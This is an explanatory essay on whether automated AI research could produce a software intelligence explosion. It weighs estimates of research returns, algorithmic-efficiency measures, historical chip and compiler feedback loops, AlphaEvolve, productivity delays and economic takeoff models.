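After about 17 months, progress is half as fast as at the start with r at 0.8, and ten times as fast with r at the higher value. Nine doublings would take about three and a half years at a constant pace, and nearly eleven years with r at 0.8. Both values of r are well inside the 90 per cent intervals for two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields.

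If r stayed at 1.39 indefinitely, the equation would give growth to infinity in about 19 months. Chan and colleagues consider this impossible, because some problems have to be solved one after another and there is a limit to how fast hardware can run. They expect r to fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

The 17-month figure also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to data too sparse to estimate each exponent separately. They hope that the ratio is more reliable. But with r still at 1.39, a tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 if λ is 0.5. With the original exponents, the time rises from 17 months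 to 29 if algorithmic efficiency starts out tripling each year, which makes its first doubling take 7.6 months.

Progress could also be faster than in the example, which begins at today's pace, because full automation could add far more AI researchers than there are people in the field now. If their arrival immediately made progress ten times as fast, and r was 0.8 with the same exponents as before, progress would then slow, returning to today's pace after about 15 months. The first year alone would still contain more than three years of progress at today's rate.

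Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion. This example suggests that a large enough initial jump could fit years of progress into months, even with r below 1. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that r mainly determines what happens in the long run. Whether such a jump is possible depends on how well research can be divided among a very large workforce and how much compute the experiments need.

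### Counting research effort

The estimates of r are only as accurate as the measures behind them, and the number of published papers is a crude measure of research labour. It leaves out people who train models without publishing, and work that begins in another field. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, often uses residual connections, which let information skip some of a network's layers. Researchers in computer vision developed that idea, but their papers do not count towards effort on language models.

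Leaving people out of the count does not bias the estimate of r if their number grows at the same rate as the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, in both staff and compute. If so, including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But ideas from outside the companies may be less useful because their inventors have not tested them at the scale of a frontier model, in which case leaving out outside research would bias r less.

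Staff numbers, by contrast, understate growth in research effort when AI agents join the workforce. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this use out of their growth rate for research effort because they judged that its share of spending was still low and had no data on it, but they note that it implies much faster growth in effort now. An estimate of r that combines recent efficiency gains with staff numbers alone would be too high, because AI systems did some of the research behind those gains.

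### Measuring algorithmic progress

Nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much a model's ability should have improved because of extra training compute, and credit the rest of the improvement to better algorithms. Compute and algorithms have improved together for years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is an attempt to explain what algorithmic efficiency covers and why so many debates about AI depend on it.

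Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit of some algorithms depends on the amount of compute. The clearest case is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network for processing text, to the Transformer in 2017 and 2018. According to the essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which summarises their work, the switch made a huge difference that grows with scale. Cunningham and colleagues report the Gundlach team's estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over eleven years, those rates would compound to about 86-fold and 24,000-fold.

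Other estimates range even more widely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the pretraining compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Estimates that include the later stages of training put the factor at 3.5 a year in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) and at ten in Epoch AI's newsletter.

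The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The analysis tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach a given score. Between 2023 and 2025, this minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. These figures measure progress in catching up with an existing level of ability, which may be easier than reaching that level for the first time.

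These differences carry straight through to r. Suppose that research effort triples each year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Each rate of algorithmic progress then implies a different r, found by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of 3:

| Measure of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining at small scale | 1.5× | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5× | 0.8 |
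| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.1 |
| Common benchmark scale (doubling every 4.5 months) | 6.3× | 1.7 |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 2.1 |
| Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2.5–3.7 |

The implied values of r are rough because the rates cover different periods and effort did not triple in every period. Even so, r can be well below the threshold or far above it, depending on the measure.

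Gains that depend on scale are a particular problem for predictions of a software intelligence explosion, in which training compute would grow slowly or not at all. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a company discovers a method that improves efficiency by only 10 per cent at its current scale. When the company later trains with a thousand times as much compute, the same method improves efficiency fourfold. An estimate of r would count all of that gain as the result of research, although most of it appeared only because the company bought more chips.

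Davidson accepts that this makes estimates of r too high but thinks the error is small. In another invented example, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use its 2026 algorithms to train a smaller model with the 2025 amount of compute, 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold. This would lower r by about a quarter, for example from 1.39 to 1.06. The correction is smaller if the company measures its progress every few months, as Davidson guesses AI companies do, because compute grows less between measurements.

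This is a good reason to want the companies' internal figures, which Davidson asks them to publish. It is less reassuring about public estimates based on a decade or more of data, because training compute grew enormously over that time. Even correcting r down by a quarter would lower the smallest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2 to 0.9.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which C stands for ability and T for training compute:

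C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help here only while A is below T. If training compute stays fixed, ability cannot exceed T², and even a large automated workforce could not raise it further until somebody built more data centres.

They also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the pattern. Companies have expected their compute to grow, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that work well on a fixed stock of chips. We cannot tell from past data how many such methods exist, because companies have had little reason to search for them.

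The historical record fits opposite models of what drives algorithmic progress. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and so has compute. Whitfill and colleagues fit this record with a model in which investment in compute feeds into algorithmic progress and a software intelligence explosion is ruled out by assumption. A model in which research labour drives most algorithmic progress can fit the same smooth trends.

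Companies have begun to release some figures. In November 2026, OpenAI published the trend in its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before the later stages of training. In reply, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss falls over time in both, but extra training compute also lowers loss, so readers cannot tell from the curves alone how much of the fall comes from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose the training compute of models released since 2024, for which outsiders have only uncertain estimates.

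### Efficiency and ability

The example of automated research assumes that research labour doubles when A doubles. This is true by definition if A measures the efficiency of running AI researchers, since a company can then run twice as many. But existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training them, and nobody knows whether r is similar for training and running.

Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of running a model with a given level of ability falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper hardware explains part of this, but they attribute a substantial fraction to software. If they are right, an automated workforce might grow faster than estimates based on training efficiency imply.

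When better training produces more capable researchers instead of more of them, a model needs an assumption about how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Ho and Whitfill, like Chan and colleagues, assume that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to A. Suppose instead that it is proportional to A^c, where c is now a fixed exponent. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(cλ−β), and progress accelerates when r is above 1/c. If doubling A increases research labour by 41 per cent, c is 0.5 and r must be above 2. If doubling A makes research labour 2.8 times as large, c is 1.5 and r must be above only about 0.67. Uncertainty about c therefore matters as much as uncertainty about r.

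There are arguments for both high and low values of r. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, Chan and colleagues say that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If they are right, gains in ability are worth more than the simple model implies. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Measuring progress by intelligence instead of efficiency would then make each year of research look less productive, and r would be lower.

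Measures of training efficiency also miss some kinds of improvement. As Kaplan notes, pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Most estimates of r leave out this training and improvements in the tools that models use. Chan and colleagues think including them could raise r.

### Beyond the historical range

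Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In an intelligence explosion, research labour might grow by several orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation implies that if the number of researchers rose without limit, progress would become infinitely fast almost at once, even though experiments would still take time to run. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the equation would hold in an intelligence explosion.

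Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers would now learn more from experiments than from further statistical work on the same data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software, to test whether a team can keep making progress with few chips. They also suggest testing how well methods discovered in small training runs work in large ones, and how much progress comes from better data instead of better algorithms. The most informative of these experiments could require a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

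## Why did computers that help design computers not cause an explosion?

Engineers have used computers to design better computers for about sixty years, and programmers have used software to write better software for even longer. Each improvement makes the next one easier, as in an intelligence explosion, yet progress in computing has stayed roughly exponential. Whether this is evidence against an explosion driven by AI depends on what limited these earlier feedback loops.

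### Chips that help to design chips

As Yudkowsky noted in 2013, the largest chips had over two billion transistors, and engineers could no longer design them without computers. Engineers describe in code what a circuit should do. A synthesis program translates this code into logic gates, small groups of transistors that carry out operations such as AND and NOT. A place-and-route program decides where each gate goes and how the wires run between them, and other programs simulate the circuit to find mistakes before a factory makes it. The finished chips go into new computers, which run these programs faster or handle larger designs, and engineers use those computers to design the next generation of chips.

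The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was the chip industry's forecast of its own needs. Its 2011 chapter *Design* records designers' productivity. One designer could complete about 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, an increase of 31.2 per cent a year. A typical chip for a portable device in 2011 had about 49 million gates and took roughly 41 designer-years of work. At the 1990 rate, it would have taken over 12,000. ITRS estimated that designing the chip's hardware cost $25.7 million, and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the methods introduced since 1993.

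Most of this 300-fold gain did not come from better software running on faster machines. Grouping the improvements that ITRS lists gives this rough division:

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Productivity multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Reusing blocks from other designs | 18 |
| Better design, modelling and checking software | 5 |
| Building chips from many identical cores | 2 |
| Engineers trained to take a block through every stage | 1.6 |

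A fivefold gain over 21 years is a doubling about every nine years. The division is approximate, because engineers also need software and fast computers to fit reused blocks together. The data are also thin. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) relayed complaints that the roadmap's well-known cost chart relied on one company's figures for a single design, and ITRS cites a Japanese estimate of 1999 productivity that is 6 to 12 times its own.

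The designers' task also grew. ITRS calculated that productivity had to more than double with each generation of chips to stop design costs from rising exponentially, so most of the gain went into larger designs. In the 1990s, many engineers feared that productivity would not grow fast enough. According to the National Academies' *Defining a Decade* (1997), chip complexity was growing by about 60 per cent a year and design productivity by about 20 per cent. At those rates, a design team would have to grow to nearly 18 times its size within a decade.

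Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, observed that the industry never felt the effects of the gap. One reason may be that companies began to reuse small blocks. By ITRS's figures, productivity grew by about 18 per cent a year between 1990 and 1995, close to the rate on which the warning was based, and then more than quadrupled in two years as this reuse began.

### Compilers that help to write compilers

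Yudkowsky's compiler, which could speed itself up only once, resembles real ones. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates. When they improve it, they first compile the new version with the old one. The resulting compiler produces faster programs but is still slow itself, because the old compiler translated it. They then use it to compile the same code again, which makes the compiler itself fast. A third pass produces an identical program, so the compiler improves no further until a programmer has another idea.

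Those ideas came slowly. In 1998, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting estimated that about 36 years of work on optimisation had made typical programs about four times as fast, a doubling every 18 years. The larger benefit was that programmers could write in languages closer to how they think and use each tool to build others.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) argued that this benefit had a limit. He divided programming into essential work, which is devising a program's concepts and fitting them together, and accidental work, which is expressing those concepts in a language and making them run on a particular machine. Most of the large gains until then had come from reducing the accidental work. As with Thorstad's bottleneck, if essential work takes a fifth of a programmer's time, tools that speed up only the accidental work can bring at most a fivefold gain. Brooks predicted that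 no single advance would bring even a tenfold improvement within a decade.

The programmer Dan Luu, quoted in *Essential and Accidental Complexity in Programming*, thinks later tools helped more than this argument allows. A programmer in 1986 had no language comparable to modern ones and could not easily find and download code that others had written. Much of the gain came from reusing earlier work, as it did with chips. Brooks's limit applies to tools that leave people to work out the concepts, but AI agents have begun to do some of that work.

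### A loop that speeds progress without running away

The innovation equation from the last section can include such tools. Suppose that research labour is N × A^φ, where N is the number of researchers, A is the level of the technology and φ (phi) measures how much better technology helps each of them. If N grows at a rate n, research labour grows at n + φg, and progress settles where:

g = r(n + φg), so g = r·n/(1 − φr)

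Suppose r is 2 and the workforce grows by 5 per cent a year. If φ is 0, so the technology does not help researchers at all, the technology improves by 10 per cent a year. The rate rises to 12.5 per cent if φ is 0.1 and 20 per cent if φ is 0.25. Progress keeps accelerating only when φ reaches 0.5. Below that, the loop makes progress faster, but progress still depends on hiring and eventually fades if the workforce stops growing.

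This fits the history of chips, in which companies needed many more researchers to keep up Moore's law even though their tools kept improving. However, gates per designer cannot be used to estimate φ, because a chip with more gates takes more design work before anyone can use it. The estimate of about 5 for r in chips already includes some of the loop's effect, since the chip researchers it covers benefited from better tools.

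### Were people the engine or the brake?

One explanation is that people and organisations drove progress in computer design, and tools only multiplied what they could do. The history of chip design supports this explanation. The largest gains came from reusing parts, which depended on engineers designing them for others to use and companies agreeing to share or license them. The explanation is also close to Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements spread across an economy.

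Yudkowsky thinks the loop was weak because it never sped up its slowest part, the engineers' brains, even as their computers became thousands of times faster. To show how much this might have mattered, he imagined that the researchers ran on the chips they designed. Suppose that chip speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers. After the first doubling, the simulated researchers think twice as fast and do the next 18 months of work in nine. The doubling after that takes four and a half months, and speed goes to infinity 36 months after the start.

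In the continuous version of the argument, y is the time that the researchers themselves experience, and chip speed is e^y. They experience time in proportion to chip speed, so:

dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

Here C is a constant, and y goes to infinity as t approaches C. With the same 18-month starting pace, this happens after about 26 months instead of 36, because the researchers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each new generation of chips.

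Yudkowsky did not believe these dates. He claimed that research should go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to speed up their own thinking. He also recognised that they would need fast tools and instruments in the physical world. The last column of the table shows the effect of assuming that half of the original 18 months goes on factory work and physical experiments, which do not speed up.

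| Doublings of chip speed | Months with human researchers | Months with researchers on their own chips | Months if half the work does not speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 32 |
| 3 | 54 | 32 | 43 |
| 5 | 90 | 35 | 62 |
| 10 | 180 | 36 | 108 |

In the last column, each doubling eventually takes nine months. Progress becomes twice as fast as before and then stays at that pace, no matter how quickly the researchers think.

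The thought experiment also treats human researchers as a constant, although the number of real engineers grew every year and their methods and software improved. Allowing for the growth in numbers makes little difference. With r at 5 and λ at 1, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 50 per cent, and the equation reaches infinity after about 42 months. If returns were weak enough (a low r), the recursive version would be slower than the original, as Yudkowsky accepted in the comments on his 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

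Yudkowsky had put a similar question to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after machines had far surpassed people. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as the machines' intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that this would be a strange coincidence, since the physics of chips should not change when AI systems start to do the research. He also considered researchers who think a million times as fast as people and so experience a year in 31 seconds. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to develop the next generation of chips, unless they spent nearly all of that time waiting for factories.

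Hanson objected to this style of reasoning. People can count transistors, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of improving a chip, and it is easy to invent quantities that give the desired answer. He preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky replied by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that a statistical pattern may stop holding when a government changes the policy that was in place when the pattern was observed. Moore's law might likewise stop holding when the researchers change. Yudkowsky also pointed out that the answer depends on which history one extrapolates from, since Kurzweil started from Moore's law and Hanson from farming and industry.

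The two explanations lead to different predictions about AI that takes over the designers' thinking. If organisations drove the gains, productivity should rise by a large multiple and then level off, as it did after earlier changes in design methods, while companies use the gain to attempt more ambitious chips. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity*, Anirudh Devgan, head of the design-software company Cadence, credited three earlier changes with about a tenfold gain each and AI-based tools with about a hundredfold. The figure for AI is a forecast, and Devgan sells the tools. Even if he is right, by his figures the earlier changes together brought a thousandfold gain without an explosion.

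If human thinking was what slowed progress, the time between improvements should keep shrinking once people are no longer involved. The evidence for this would be a series of gains, each making the next come sooner without a larger workforce. A single large gain would not be enough.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from the AI company Google DeepMind, is one of the clearest recent cases of AI improving the systems it runs on. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the system had found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power worldwide. The system also achieved a 23 per cent speedup in one of the core routines used to train Gemini, the family of language models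 that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

The faster routine reduced Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This implies that the routine took up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of ordinary progress.

The saving in people's time was much larger. AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert work on such routines with days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers were regularly using the system to design the company's next AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months of intensive work. The chips also include an unusual circuit that it proposed.

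These results support Yudkowsky on one point, since some design work became many times faster once a machine did the thinking. But people still choose the problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer must first supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The method works where a computer can score an answer quickly and reliably, and a computer cannot score decisions about what the next model should be able to do in that way. The examples are also successes that the company selected, and they do not show whether each improvement has made the next one come sooner.

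In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the present loop in AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. The present loop's value of Yudkowsky's k, the further improvement that each improvement makes possible, would then be 0.1 to 0.2, and the loop would add only about 11 to 25 per cent to gains from other sources. This estimate is more pessimistic than most of the values of r in the last section suggest. Naam stresses the need for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

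### Why firms waited for the benefits of computers

Chip designers were quick to use computers, but most businesses took much longer to benefit from them. In 1987, after years of heavy investment in computers and slow productivity growth, the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), using the history of electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power to the machines. Many of the first factories to adopt electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then use lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange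 machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

American factories were slow to switch to electric motors because the old buildings still worked, and because engineers, architects and managers had to learn to plan a different kind of factory. Motors supplied under 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations opened.

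Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found a similar but shorter delay with computers. In *Computing Productivity* (2003), they studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers added about as much to output as one would expect from their cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to investments that firms made alongside the computers, such as training staff, redesigning processes and changing which decisions employees made.

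*Beyond Computation* (2000) describes a manufacturer that bought flexible, computer-controlled machinery that could switch quickly between products. Its workers still avoided switching products, because stopping the old machines had been expensive. The company eventually moved the machinery to a new site with young employees who had not learned the old habits. Productivity there rose so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

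Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why such changes can lower measured productivity before raising it. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day and assigns ten workers to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls too, although the ten are creating something valuable. Later, all 100 workers use the new processes and make 130 units. The statistics then count the whole increase as a gain in productivity, although part of it is a return on the earlier work. Correcting for this kind of hidden investment in computer hardware and software raised the estimated level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 per cent.

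Recent US productivity figures show no explosion. Output per hour grew 2.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, published in November. The agency's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 2.4 per cent in December. Growth has averaged 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 per cent since 1947.

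The economy is therefore doing better than in the 2010s and about as well as its long-run average. The J-curve predicts modest growth while firms are still adapting to AI, but growth would also be modest if AI were not very useful to them, and these figures do not show which explanation is right. They are also a poor measure of research inside AI companies, whose staff are a tiny part of the workforce.

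### How far the lessons apply to an AI company

An AI company can reorganise its research much faster than a manufacturer can rebuild a factory. Most of the work is code and experiments, so a team can change its procedures within days. The people who build the agents are also the first to use them, and when they find a fault they can train the next model to avoid it. Research can speed up before any outside customer changes how it works. The forty years that electric motors took, and even the five to seven years in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's study, are therefore poor guides to how long an AI company would take to benefit from its own agents.

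Companies that use agents still need to reorganise. A company that gives agents to its researchers but otherwise works as before is like a factory that bought a motor and kept the shafts. To get more from systems like AlphaEvolve, it has to turn more of its research into problems that a program can score, which takes time from researchers who could be improving the next model directly. Agents may also improve so quickly that procedures designed around one model are out of date within months. The company would then spend much of its time at the bottom of the J-curve, even though each adjustment was quick. Its data centres and the factories that make its chips are still slow to build, as factories were in David's account.

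In all these cases, there was a delay while people learned the new routines, and a firm could not copy an experienced workforce. AI agents could remove much of that delay if they learned to redesign the research process, because a company could give an improved routine to every agent at once. The remaining delay would come from work that the company could not, or would not, hand over to the agents.

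## What if some research tasks still need people?

A company might hand most of its research to AI agents and still need people for the rest. The innovation equation gives very different results for research that people do alone and research that AI systems do alone. A model of the period when both do research needs a rule for how much the remaining human work slows the rest.

The simplest rule is Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers and puts the bottlenecks that Thorstad and Brooks described into a general form. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as it used to:

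overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

The bottom of the fraction is the time the whole job now takes, as a fraction of the time it took before.

| Share of the work AI does | AI ten times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 20× |

If AI agents work ten times as fast as people, raising their share of the research work from 80 to 95 per cent nearly doubles the overall speed-up. Making the agents infinitely fast while their share stays at 80 per cent increases the speed-up by less.

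The share s is a share of people's time. If coding took half of a research team's time and AI now does 80 per cent of the coding, s is 0.4. Even if AI did its part instantly, the research would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

### Replacing one kind of labour with another

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. Researchers have more freedom than that. If code becomes almost free, a team can try ten rough versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists measure this freedom by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which shows how easily one input can replace another. Giving human and AI labour equal weight:

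Y = (½H^ρ + ½M^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is research output, H is human labour and M is AI labour, and all three start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = √(H × M). Suppose that AI labour rises a hundredfold and human labour stays the same:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× |
| 0.3 | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.98× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2 | 30× |
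| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 50.5× |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited AI labour would only double output. At an elasticity of 1, each hundredfold increase in AI labour would raise output tenfold, with no upper limit.

In this example, people keep to their own half of the work, but when AI takes over a task, the people who did it can move to another. Suppose AI takes over 80 per cent of research tasks and can do unlimited amounts of each. If everybody moves to the other 20 per cent, each of those tasks gets five times as many people as before.

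| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Nobody moves | Everybody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 5× |
| 0.3 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 5× | 25× |

If h is the share of tasks left to people, the last column is (1/h)^(1/(1−σ)). With fixed proportions this is 1/h, the limit that Amdahl's law sets. Moving people to the remaining tasks makes a fivefold difference in every row, so a forecast depends heavily on whether a company's programmers can become good at those tasks. An engineer who has spent ten years repairing infrastructure may be no better than a newcomer at deciding what to research.

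### Davidson's model of a gradual handover

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built this kind of substitution into a model of AI and the world economy. As companies train their largest models with more effective compute, AI can do more cognitive tasks. It then speeds up research on software and chips, which raises effective compute further and allows AI to do still more tasks.

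Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to the point when it could do all of them. A task counts once organisations would profit from making the changes needed to hand it to AI and could make them within a year. His best guess is that training AI at the end point takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it at the starting point, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

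People in the model change jobs without delay. According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, once AI produces slightly more output on a task than people used to, it becomes worthwhile for all the people doing that task to move to tasks that AI has not yet taken over. If AI takes over writing emails, for example, people spend more time on coding, and AI then has to produce more code to replace them than it would have before.

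In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the handover takes about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about five if it does a growing share. In the five-year case, effective compute grows about sixfold a year on average instead of roughly doubling. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median was about three years, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is lower than the best guess partly because Davidson assumed in some runs that research on AI is much easier to automate than other work. The median is 4.3 years if the count starts when AI could automate 20 per cent of software and hardware research.

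These results show how much partial automation could matter, since most of the fall from 12 years to five comes while people still have work to do. We can learn little from them about tasks that AI might never do, because they cover only the runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. The model also leaves out the supply of data and the time between developing an AI system and deploying it. After allowing for such delays and for sudden jumps in ability, Davidson kept a median of three years but widened the 80 per cent range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

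The same model has a severe bottleneck outside research. If physical capital and technology stayed fixed, even infinite cognitive labour would only roughly quadruple world output, because it can't replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house.

### Weak links

Charles Jones, who introduced the innovation equation, thinks bottlenecks of this kind will delay most of the gains from AI. Computers can do vast calculations almost instantly, but people still decide which hypothesis to test. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth will not speed up much until AI has taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit everything else.

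Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. However good the other parts were, they could not make up for the seals. Jones's historical evidence is that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the 1870s. Electric power, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and some of them automated parts of research, but none changed the long-run rate.

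Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on the argument. In their model, a machine or a person can do any given task, but different tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of 0.3. If tasks that account for a share c of all costs became free and unlimited, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. Unlimited free software would therefore raise output by 2 per cent if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if it were 0.3. With σ at 0.3, making half of all labour unlimited and free, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. These figures assume that nobody changes jobs, so they leave out the gain from people moving to the remaining tasks.

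Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 per cent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in productivity would have been lost. This result supports the idea that the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

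The estimate depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". On their main figures, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

They simulated a future economy in which automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant 2 per cent growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then goes to infinity before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

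Their model is poorly suited to predicting the speed of AI research itself. It treats research and ordinary production as one process that AI automates at a single rate, so a company in the model can't automate its research while hospitals and building sites carry on as before. Its elasticity describes a whole economy, where writing more software can't make up for a shortage of nurses. Research tasks might replace one another more easily. For example, a team that is unsure which experiment is best can run more of them. Nobody has measured this elasticity for the tasks inside an AI company.

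### Can automation outrun the drag?

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (2026) summarises a model with the opposite emphasis, developed by Tom Davidson with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. The model has separate sectors for AI software, computer chips and ordinary goods. AI labour improves software and chips, both of which make AI labour more plentiful, and the extra output pays for still more chips.

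With an elasticity of 1, AI would need to do only 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector for growth to become explosive, meaning that output goes to infinity in finite time. Doing 8 per cent would double the long-run growth rate. The threshold is low because the loops strengthen one another. Research on chips matters most, and automating a task in it does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

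Passing the threshold does not guarantee fast growth. Davidson and colleagues note that output could take many decades to go to infinity if the loops were only just strong enough. In a rough calculation that assumes full automation of software research and a little automation elsewhere, output goes to infinity in less than six years.

Setting the elasticity to 1 also leaves out the weak links, as the four of them acknowledge. With a lower elasticity, adding more AI labour when it is already plentiful raises output by less each time, and growth gradually slows. They accept that this drag is important but find that AI can overcome it if it takes over new tasks fast enough.

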